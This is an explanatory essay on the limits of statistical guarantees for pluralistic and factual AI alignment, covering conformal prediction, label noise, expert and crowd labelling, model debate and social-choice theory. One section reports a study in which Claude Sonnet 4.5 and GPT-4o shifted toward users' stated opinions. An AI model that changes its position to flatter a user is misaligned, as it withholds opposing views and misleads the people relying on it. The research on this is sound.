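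Even perfect calibration doesn't show which views the same people hold. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether a response should mention the mother's safety, and also on whether it should mention her earlier wishes. Half of them might want both and half neither, or all four combinations might be equally common. The pairwise shares are the same in both cases, so a calibrated ensemble could include reward models for combinations of views that nobody holds.

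A developer may also want to remove reward models that disagree with nearly everyone, in case they favour extreme responses. Halpern and colleagues show how to do this with a limited loss of calibration. But in the population with the fixed 10% minority, a reward model that always matches the minority's preferences disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that always matches the majority's. Removing outliers could therefore remove the minority's view altogether.

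Overall measures of fit can hide a similar omission. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend checking separately for missing answers and for groups whose errors cancel out.

Training a model on survey results can bring its answers closer to the public's on similar questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on US opinion surveys. This reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions. The improvements carried over only to related topics, and the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks changed unpredictably.

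### False balance

A response that lists several views can make a weak one seem as credible as a strong one. Critics of journalism call this false balance or "bothsidesism", and Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism could contribute to it. Their definition makes this more likely. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular falsehood can qualify without evidence.

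They suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. For values, popular support may be the relevant figure, and saying that "about two-thirds of people would approve" corrects the impression that opinion is evenly divided. But popular support can mislead on questions of fact, because most people may be wrong. A response to the care-home question can therefore present opposing views on how much the mother's wishes should count, but it should describe the evidence on whether people live longer in care homes. Stray and colleagues made the same distinction when they chose their issues, which included whether to tax carbon but not whether the climate is changing.

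### Views that should not count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to representing people's preferences as they are, because people hold systematic misconceptions, reward those who agree with them over those who correct them, and in some places treat bribery as normal. They argue that a system trained on such preferences would reproduce these faults, even though most people, on reflection, want AI systems to be accurate and honest. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Above that floor, they argue, systems should reflect the many legitimate ways of trading off values.

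Supporters of pluralism can accept much of this, since describing a view is different from acting on it. An assistant can accurately report that many people tolerate bribery without helping anyone pay a bribe. The floor also leaves most of the care-home question open. It would stop the assistant from helping the brother forge his mother's signature, but it allows both "permissible" and "wrong" as answers.

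Deciding where the floor should be is harder. Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their floor reflects a particular culture, and reply that outside tests exist for its parts, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. Outside tests work better for accuracy than for lawfulness, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

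Excluding views also changes what a guarantee means. A response that includes four of six views has viewpoint coverage of 67%. If the developer excludes the two missing views as below the floor, coverage rises to 100% without any change to the response. The developer should therefore decide which views to exclude before measuring, and publish the list.

### Agreeing with everyone in turn

Suppose 65 users tell an assistant they favour moving their mother, 35 say they oppose it, and the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers match the population's shares exactly, but no user hears an opposing view. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that research on pluralistic alignment has neglected this problem because it measures a system's answers across all users. The answer that matters to the brother is the one he gets after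 stating his opinion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to acknowledge the limits of any view they express, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change position only for good reasons, not because the user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move toward the user's view and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons. The scores depend on what the researchers count as a good reason, which they acknowledge is open to dispute. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* provides some independent support. It compared models' responses with claims from online discussions and found that viewpoint coverage fell when the models had information about the user's beliefs.

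A developer can extend the guarantee about people to include this case. The developer puts the care-home question to the assistant once with no opinion stated, once from a user who favours the move and once from a user who opposes it. Each of the 500 people reads all three responses and answers yes only if their view is in every one. Each person still gives a single yes or no, so the margin remains 5.5 points. This would detect an assistant that drops opposing views as soon as it learns what the user thinks, but not one that drops them only after the user has argued for a while. To detect that, the developer would have to test whole conversations.

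## What can be guaranteed about disputed facts and policy forecasts?

Whether people with dementia live longer at home than in a care home is a question of fact, so a useful guarantee would be about the truth rather than opinion. But the developer's labels come from people or documents that may be mistaken.

### When wrong labels do little harm

In the worst case, coverage of the truth falls short of the target by the full rate of label error, but coverage is often much higher. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. With a 90% coverage target, the sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. The model usually assigns a low probability to a careless label, which gives the label a high nonconformity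 score. High scores raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger.

Whether wrong labels cause the system to miss the truth more often than the error limit allows depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 20% of the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, and the error limit is 10%. If the mistakes are random and the model always ranks the true answer first, its top answer matches the label 80% of the time. To cover 90% of the labels, the system has to return both answers on half the questions, so the answers it returns always include the true one. But if the raters and the model all learned from the same mistaken textbook, the model's top answer matches every label. The system then returns one answer per question, and that answer is true only 80% of the time. The second dataset would look better to the developer, because the raters agree and the system returns fewer answers.

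Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, give a general condition. Let S be the score of the true label and S̃ the score of the recorded one. Coverage of the truth is at least 1 − α if

P(S̃ ≤ t) ≤ P(S ≤ t) for every t,

which means that recorded labels tend to fit the model's predictions worse than true ones do. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the inequality only has to hold at the threshold actually used. The textbook example violates it, because the recorded labels fit the model better than the truth does.

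In simulations, Einbinder and colleagues found that coverage also fell when the rarest label was often recorded as the most common one, as happens when doctors mark a few abnormal scans as normal. For numerical answers, coverage fell when the errors all pushed in one direction or pulled values toward the average. Experts who shade their estimates toward the consensus would produce the second kind of error.

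They conclude that users can feel safe unless the noise is adversarial. That seems reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks, but raters of disputed facts often read the same reports, so they can share a mistake without anyone being malicious. The photograph test couldn't have detected a shared mistake, because it treated the majority's label as the truth.

If the mistakes are random, a developer can even correct for them. Suppose a known share ε of labels has been replaced by labels drawn at random. The share of recorded labels scoring below any threshold is then a mixture,

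F_recorded = (1 − ε) F_true + ε F_random.

The developer can compute F_random by scoring random labels, solve for F_true and use it to choose the threshold, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes. This removes the excess caution, but it doesn't help with a shared misconception because that doesn't follow the formula.

### Removing claims until the rest are supported

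An answer about dementia care contains many factual claims, some better supported than others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful ones:

1. Split each answer into separate claims and score each claim's reliability, for instance by counting how many of five fresh answers repeat it.
2. For each calibration question, label every claim as supported or not, and find the lowest cutoff that removes all the unsupported ones.
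3. From these cutoffs, take the one at the same rank as in split conformal prediction.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below that cutoff.

The method removes claims from an answer so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is supported. On 50 biographies written by GPT-4, it raised the share that were fully supported from under a third to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims.

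An empty answer also counts as fully supported, so a system can meet the guarantee by returning very little. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) scored claims by how closely three models agreed on them. At a 90% target, the system kept 3.1% of the supported claims in a set of biographies and returned nothing for 60% of the prompts. Before filtering, the answers averaged 41 claims, most of them unsupported, and a single unsupported claim left in an answer makes the whole answer fail. Scoring by agreement did keep more than three times as many supported claims as using the best single model's score. But it also lowers the score of a correct claim that only one model rates as true, so on a disputed question it could remove a minority view that is right.

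"Supported" means the claim follows from a chosen reference, according to a chosen judge. Mohri and Hashimoto note that the theorem works with any yes-or-no judge, including an automated one. They labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the subjective ones as supported. Under that rule, "moving her would be cruel" could stay in an answer after "moving her would shorten her life" was removed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if the retrieved documents support it. Two systems could therefore both guarantee 90% factuality and treat the same opinion differently.

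The judge can also be wrong. Rahali and colleagues compared a model's verdicts with people's on 200 claims, and the model accepted 9 of the 28 that people considered unsupported. Calibration counts such claims as successes, so the true rate of fully supported answers may be lower than the stated rate.

### When the sources conflict

If one study finds that people live longer in care homes and another finds the opposite, each claim follows from one of the studies. A method that checks only whether a source supports a claim could keep either claim or both.

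*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a method that returns two separately calibrated sets of passages for each claim, one for and one against. If a claim has genuine evidence on both sides, each set includes at least one genuine passage with probability at least 1 − α. The two chances of failure add up to at most 2α, so both sets succeed with probability at least 1 − 2α. One test claim was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain day. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and 40,627, and the system put one in each set. With α at 5%, both sets succeeded on 92.1% of two-sided claims, compared with a guaranteed 90%. On a different dataset, coverage fell short of the target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

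The guarantee covers which evidence is included, not whether the claim is true, a limit Jenkins and Cardei summarize as "Inclusion is not truth". It also applies only when the retrieved documents contain genuine evidence on the side in question. If nothing credible contradicts a claim, the system may still list irrelevant passages as refutations, which is one way to create false balance.

Other systems add a verdict for conflicting evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the program requires the verdict "conflicting evidence" whenever the judge model has found passages both for and against a claim. Merely allowing such a verdict isn't enough, since *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judge models underuse verdicts such as "mixed" when they are allowed to give them. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) separates conflicts caused by outdated information from those caused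 by misinformation, and tells the model to prefer official bodies, peer-reviewed work and major news outlets. That preference is sensible for most questions but less helpful when people are disputing whether the official body is right.

### Labels from expert panels

A developer who wants labels closer to the truth might ask a panel of experts. The usual argument for this relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of n voters is right with probability p > ½ on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as n grows. At p = 0.6, the majority of a panel of 5 is right 68% of the time, and that of a panel of 101 about 98%. If p is below ½, the probability that the majority is right falls toward 0 as n grows.

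The weak point of a majority-vote guarantee is the assumption that experts err independently. Suppose a flawed but famous study bears on 20% of the questions, and each expert is right 30% of the time on those and 70% of the time on the rest, or 62% overall. A majority vote of 101 such experts is almost always wrong on the affected 20% and almost always right on the rest, and adding experts will never raise its accuracy above 80%. Biases that differ between experts do much less damage, because a consensus is wrong only where at least half the voters share an error, as *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows for panels of models.

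Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the same problem for two judges who wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, but this can be as high as 5% when they aren't. Pairing language models from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

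Some shared errors can be detected without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. In their worst comparison, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check gives only a lower bound because it misses misconceptions that people or models hold consistently, such as those of an expert panel misled by the famous study.

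### Labels from opposed camps

If shared errors are the problem, a developer could look for agreement among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the social network X, does this for notes that volunteers write to correct misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the algorithm, which Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), fits the ratings with

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

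Here μ is an overall baseline, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if i_n is at least about 0.4.

Suppose the algorithm places two camps at +1 and −1, the first camp supplies 80% of the raters, and μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone. Note A seems helpful to 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second. Note B seems helpful to 75% and 65%. Note A wins a plain vote by 74% to 73%. But the equation fits its ratings with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.4, and fits Note B's with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.05, so only Note B appears. (These figures leave out the penalties that the real algorithm uses to avoid overfitting.)

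The notes that pass seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. If those notes were a random sample, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such notes are less than entirely accurate. This is a kind of guarantee, but it covers only vaccine notes from that period and relies on the researchers' judgment of accuracy.

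The method also leaves many posts without a label. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and 209 of them had no note visible to all users. The questions that divide the camps most are the least likely to get a label, so a system calibrated on published notes has had little testing on them. The method also readily accepts a false belief that both camps hold.

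### Labels from later events

Events can show that a belief is wrong even when everyone shares it. If a forecaster gives a range for next year's unemployment rate, the statistics office eventually publishes the actual figure. That figure is the label, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the economy, though people still have to define unemployment.

Forecasting questions that have already resolved differ from those that are still open. Take 100 questions of the form "will this happen within five years?", and suppose the answer will turn out to be yes for half of them. A question can resolve as yes at any time, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline. After one year, perhaps ten questions have resolved, all of them as yes. A developer who calibrated on those ten would be using a sample in which every event happened. The developer can avoid this bias by waiting the full five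 years or by asking only questions that resolve on a fixed date.

Other questions never resolve, perhaps because they are vague or because nobody collects the data. If 600 of 1,000 questions resolve and the system covers 90% of those, its coverage over all 1,000 could be between 54% and 94%. Forecasters also prefer questions with clear, early answers, so a track record on next quarter's inflation is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting the effect of a care policy over 20 years.

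### Calibrating a debate between models

When a question has no settled answer, a developer might let several models debate it and accept the answer they agree on. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes "conformal social choice" as a safeguard. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds and state a probability for each option. The system averages the probabilities and builds a prediction set from the average in the usual way. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, it passes the question to a person.

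The safeguard was needed because 23.9% of the 1,963 questions on which the models disagreed at first ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Including questions on which the models agreed from the start, there were 586 unanimous wrong answers. With a 5% error limit, the prediction set contained more than one answer in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have passed them on. It would also have passed on 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed on the correct answer. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the average probability of the top answer is at least 95%, caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and passed on 26.8% of the correct ones. On law questions, the version that stops at the first single-answer set resolved only 6.2% of cases itself. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to that version, because the guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance and this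 version chooses the round by looking at the sets.

The method pools the models' opinions and calibrates them against an answer key, which was available because every question came from a benchmark with known answers. Despite its name, it doesn't decide among people's preferences. For a disputed fact, the developer would have to get the key from one of the three sources above, and the key would include that source's errors. A value question has no answer key, so the developer would have only someone's judgments to calibrate against.

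The calibration data also has to reflect the conditions of the debate. Wang and colleagues calibrated each round separately, so their data already included the effects of peer pressure. Hu and Su calibrated on answers given without pressure, and they report that a similar rule for deciding whether to act or escalate failed when the other agents were unanimously wrong.

### Separating forecasts from weights

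The question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" combines forecasts of what would happen with judgments about how much each outcome matters. A guarantee should cover only the forecasts, because events can in principle test them and nothing comparable can test the judgments.

Suppose a system predicts that a rise would increase incomes by 3 to 5 units and reduce employment by 1 to 4 units, and that each range has 95% coverage. Each range misses at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time, by the same reasoning that Jenkins and Cardei use for their two sets. Let w be the importance of a unit of employment relative to a unit of income. The net benefit is

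income gain − w × employment loss.

If both ranges hold, the worst case is 3 − 4w and the best case is 5 − w. The worst case is positive when w is below 0.75, so the policy is better than doing nothing for anyone who weights employment at less than 0.75 times income. The best case is negative when w is above 5, so the policy is worse than doing nothing for anyone who weights employment at more than 5 times income. For weights in between, the net effect could be positive or negative. For example, it is between −5 and +3 when w = 2.

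The 90% guarantee applies to everyone at once, because whether the two ranges hold doesn't depend on anybody's weights. A trade unionist and an employer can use the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions without either making a factual mistake. A developer who knew that a user had w = 2 could instead calibrate the net benefit directly. This would often give a narrower range, but it would be valid only for that weight.

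The guarantee can fail for the policies a government adopts. Suppose forecasters assess 1,000 proposals and the government adopts the 100 that look clearly beneficial by its own weights. A 90% guarantee allows 100 failures among the 1,000, and these could be the same 100 proposals the government adopts. This is a realistic danger because overly optimistic forecasts are more likely to lead to adoption.

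### Why policies rarely form an exchangeable sample

To get a 95% range by conformal prediction, the forecaster needs at least 19 past policies with known effects, and with exactly 19, the largest past error sets the width. Finding even 19 comparable minimum wage rises is hard because past rises started from different wage levels, in different labour markets, and at different points in the business cycle. Governments also tend to raise the minimum wage when the economy is strong or when earlier rises seemed to go well, so the next case is related to the previous ones in a way that depends on their order.

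The labels are also in dispute, because a policy's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. After New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records and found a loss. A forecaster who calibrates on one team's estimates gets a guarantee about that team's future estimates. If most economists share a faulty assumption, the forecast ranges can be narrow and agree with the published literature but still miss the real effect.

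Randomized pilots come closest to meeting the requirements. If a government draws 50 of 200 districts at random and introduces a home-care subsidy there, outcomes in those 50 are exchangeable with what the other 150 would have experienced under the same subsidy. The other 150 show what happens without the subsidy. A forecaster can calibrate one range on each group and combine the two ranges as in the minimum wage example. But the result describes a subsidy in a quarter of the districts. If every district introduces it at once, demand for carers rises everywhere and pushes up their wages, so the pilot no longer resembles the policy.

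## Who chooses the loss, the error limit and the people who count?

The forecaster in the minimum wage example left the weight w to each reader, but chose 95% coverage without asking anyone. The proof also works for 80% or 99%, so the forecaster needs some other reason to prefer 95%. Every guarantee also depends on a choice of loss and of reference population. Philosophers of science argued about such choices decades before conformal prediction existed.

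### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. He thought this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

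The error limit α expresses Rudner's decision as a number. A system that leaves "wrong" out of a prediction set in effect rejects that answer, and α determines how much evidence that rejection requires. A developer who sets α to 10% for questions about both restaurant tips and care homes treats mistakes about the two as equally serious.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For example, a physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine contains active virus. Because their stakes differ, they need a probability they can each act on rather than a single verdict.

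Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about that degree of belief.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that scientists face inductive risk before they have any probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and one who doesn't risks the opposite. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on that choice.

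### Can a system report only probabilities or sets?

Rudner's argument also applies to prediction sets, because their contents depend on α. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. A developer could try this by setting α close to zero, but the set for the care-home question would then contain every possible answer.

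A developer could also publish the conformal p-value of each answer and let users apply their own error limits. This comes closer to what Jeffrey had in mind, but each user would have to choose a limit before seeing the p-values. Users could also easily misread them, since a p-value of 0.3 doesn't mean an answer has a 30% chance of being right.

An assistant that reports a calibrated probability needs no error limit, but it still needs labels, and Douglas's argument applies to them. The developer has to choose the annotators and decide whether they may answer "maybe" and whether to calibrate on their individual labels or on majority votes. Using majority votes would make the assistant more confident where people disagree. Jeffrey's reply therefore works best for forecasts, where later events supply the labels. For a conflict of values, the reported probability is only the share of some chosen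 group who would give a particular answer.

### Same probability, different decisions

Even people who agree on a probability can disagree about what to do. Suppose a platform's moderators all accept that a post has probability p of being harmful. Let C_fp be the cost of removing a harmless post (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of leaving a harmful one up (a false negative). Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Removal is therefore better when

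p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold for removal is a 0.5 probability that the post is harmful. If wrongful removal is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. When a post has a 60% probability of being harmful, a moderator who thinks the mistakes are equally bad should remove it, and one who thinks wrongful removal is three times as bad should leave it up, though neither is mistaken about the post. With the losses in Yadav's moderation audit, the threshold is one in six.

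A guarantee about the overall error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful. One system removes nothing, so it makes 50 errors. Another removes all 50 harmful posts along with 50 harmless ones, so it also makes 50 errors. Both meet a 5% limit. If wrongful removal is three times as bad as leaving a harmful post up, the second system does three times as much damage as the first. The reverse is true if leaving a harmful post up is three times as bad as wrongful removal.

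### Enforcing a trade-off

A developer can instead limit one kind of loss and do as well as possible on something else. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, do this with two models. The Primary pursues the main goal, such as helpfulness or low cost. The Guardian, which can also be a human expert or a simple rule, protects something else, such as safety or accuracy. For each question, the system works like this:

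1. The Primary scores every possible answer, and the system keeps those within λ of the top score.
2. If only one answer is left, the system returns it.
3. Otherwise, the system returns whichever remaining answer the Guardian scores highest.

The loss is the Guardian's highest score among all the answers minus its highest score among the answers that remain. Suppose the Primary scores three answers 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30 for helpfulness, and the Guardian scores them 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0 for safety. At λ = 0.1, only the first answer remains, so the loss is 0.6. At λ = 0.2, the second remains too, and the loss falls to 0.1. At λ = 0.5, all three remain and the loss is zero.

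Raising λ never increases the loss, so the developer can use conformal risk control to find the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α. That λ lets the Primary decide as often as the limit allows.

Overman and Bayati first tried to save money without losing much accuracy. The Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, and the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1 (both are now old). On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, nano alone got 55.9% right for about 3 cents per 1,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 alone got 83.3% right for 62 cents. With the loss of accuracy limited to 10 percentage points, the combined system got 76.6% right for 41 cents, which was 3 points better than choosing between the models at random for the same money. With a limit of 25 points, it did about 1 point worse than random choice.

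The second experiment tested a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. It used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies. Annotators had marked one reply as more helpful and the other as safer. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness alone. The Guardian was a rule that chose the reply with the lower severity rating, on a scale from 0 to 3. The loss was the excess severity, which is how much higher the chosen reply's severity rating was than the other reply's.

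| Setting | Chose the more helpful reply | Average excess severity |
|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.68 |
| Limit of 0.6 | 47.5% | 0.57 |
| Limit of 0.3 | 32.5% | 0.25 |
| Limit of 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.08 |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 |

The system met the limit at every setting. Overman and Bayati also prove that, under some extra assumptions, no other threshold that meets the limit would serve the Primary's goal noticeably better. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer a limit of 0.3 to one of 0.1. Whoever sets the limit decides how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and the method then keeps the system within that limit.

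Defining the loss involves further choices. An average excess severity of 0.3 could mean that replies are one level too severe on 30% of prompts, or three levels too severe on 10%. Both cases have the same average loss, though many people wouldn't consider them equally bad.

Even the annotators' two safety labels, the choice of the safer reply and the severity rating, sometimes conflicted. The Guardian chose the more helpful reply 15.6% of the time, which would have been impossible if the reply marked as safer had always had the lower severity rating. A developer who calibrated on the other safety label would be protecting something slightly different.

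Overman and Bayati call the limit "user-specified", but that user is whoever deploys the system. The sister who asks an assistant about her mother doesn't set the limit and probably doesn't know it exists.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that these choices are a matter of governance. LaCroix compares people who use AI systems to principals who delegate work to an agent, and distinguishes three sources of trouble. The system may have the wrong objective, the principals may not know enough about what it does, or they may want different things. A guarantee helps with the lack of knowledge, because it limits how often a stated loss will occur. It can't show that the loss was the right one or that it reflects the interests of everyone affected. LaCroix wants institutions to keep deciding whether a system is aligned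 enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and to let affected people contest the answers.

### Can a vote set the terms?

Voting is one way to make these decisions, but nobody can ask a whole population about every setting. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies how to decide from a sample. Each observation records a randomly drawn person's opinion on a randomly drawn issue. The voting rule then chooses from a list of feasible packages, each containing one decision for every issue. When all the issues are yes-or-no, majority vote chooses the package that agrees with the most sampled opinions.

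If the list is long enough, some package will match the sample well by luck. This risk depends on the list's VC dimension, which is the largest number of issues on which the packages include every possible combination of yes and no. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed this measure in statistical learning theory.

Suppose each package is a possible error limit, and each issue is a question such as "Should the limit be above 5%?" Any one question can be answered yes or no, depending on the package. But a limit above 10% is also above 5%, so the answer can't be no to "above 5%?" and yes to "above 10%?" for the same package. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If a developer could switch 20 settings on or off independently, the VC dimension would be 20.

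Let V be the VC dimension. Qiu proves that a sample of

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

opinions is enough, where c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. With probability at least 1 − δ, every package's rate of agreement with the sample is then within ε of its rate of agreement with the population.

The winning package's agreement with the population is therefore within 2ε of the best package's. The winner's agreement with the population is at most ε below its agreement with the sample, which is at least as high as the best package's agreement with the sample. That, in turn, is at most ε below the best package's agreement with the population.

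For a short list of 20 packages, with 1,000 sampled opinions and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of about 5.8 percentage points. The winner's agreement with the population is therefore at most 11.6 points below the best package's.

This bounds the gap between the sample and the population, but it doesn't guarantee that the population's views are right. If most people have false beliefs about care homes, a larger sample will reproduce those beliefs more exactly. The bound also holds whether the developer samples carers, all adults in one country or its own employees, so it can't show that any of these is the right group to sample.

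The choice of issues also affects which package scores higher, because issues that come up more often count for more. Suppose package A agrees with 70% of opinions on medical issues and 40% on political ones, and package B agrees with 50% and 65%. If both kinds of issue are equally common in the sample, B has the higher overall agreement, 57.5% to 55%. If medical issues are twice as common as political ones, A does, 60% to 55%. Majority vote can also overrule the same minority on every issue. Proportional slates and group-wise guarantees address this problem in different ways.

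### Voting on three or more options

Voting becomes harder when an issue has more than two options. Suppose people vote on whether an assistant should give a verdict on contested questions, list the main views or decline to answer. A third of them rank these options in that order. Another third prefer listing, then declining, then a verdict. The rest prefer declining, then a verdict, then listing. Two-thirds prefer a verdict to listing, two-thirds prefer listing to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to a verdict. Whichever option the developer chooses, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

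Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can fully escape problems of this kind. Qiu adapts the theorem to rules that see only a sample, and asks for three properties:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule almost never ranks them the other way round.
- The rule's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Unless people are split exactly evenly between two options, the rule almost always ranks them the same way once the sample is large.

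With three or more options, no rule has all three properties for every possible population. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and assumes that everyone within a block agrees. No pair of options can then tie, so the third property makes the rule settle on a definite ranking as the sample grows. The rule would then be an ordinary voting rule with each block as a voter. Because it treats people as interchangeable, no single block can dictate the result. The rule would therefore have all the properties that Arrow proved incompatible.

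Qiu's stronger theorem covers cases in which decisions constrain each other, as when a jury thinks it unfair to punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. Ranking x above y is "privileged" if every feasible package that ranks y above x remains feasible when the two swap places. If privileged pairs form a loop through three or more options, the impossibility still holds. Otherwise, a satisfactory rule exists for at least some lists of packages.

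A larger sample can't solve any of these problems, but they may be easier in real populations than in the worst case. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting has a stable winner, the median favourite. Error limits lie on a line, so people could probably vote on α. Some might not fit Black's condition. For instance, someone who thinks a 20% limit would create false confidence might prefer either a 1% limit or no guarantee at all. Different ways of weighing errors don't usually lie on a line, so a vote on the loss is more likely to produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

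Voters may also misreport their preferences to get a better result, a problem Qiu leaves for later work. Somebody has to decide who may vote, too. Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983 that people can't settle this by voting, because they would first need to know who may vote on it.

### How companies measure political even-handedness

AI companies have mostly chosen their own standards for political questions. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from various political positions. A language model graded the responses for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own or covering only one side. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, most of which aren't about politics, so the rate could be far higher for political ones.

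Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same kind of request from opposite political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally good. Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% on this measure, but it acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of cases. An assistant that argues equally well for whichever side the user favours does well on the first measure, even if no user hears the other side. Neither company's test measures whether people on both sides approve of the same response, which is how Stray and colleagues define neutrality.

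These tests also don't support a guarantee about real conversations, because Anthropic constructed the pairs itself instead of drawing them at random from users' requests. If it had drawn them at random and 5% had failed, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true failure rate below about 8.3% with 95% confidence.

### What the US government requires

President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour. Naming one side's position in a definition of neutrality is itself a political choice.

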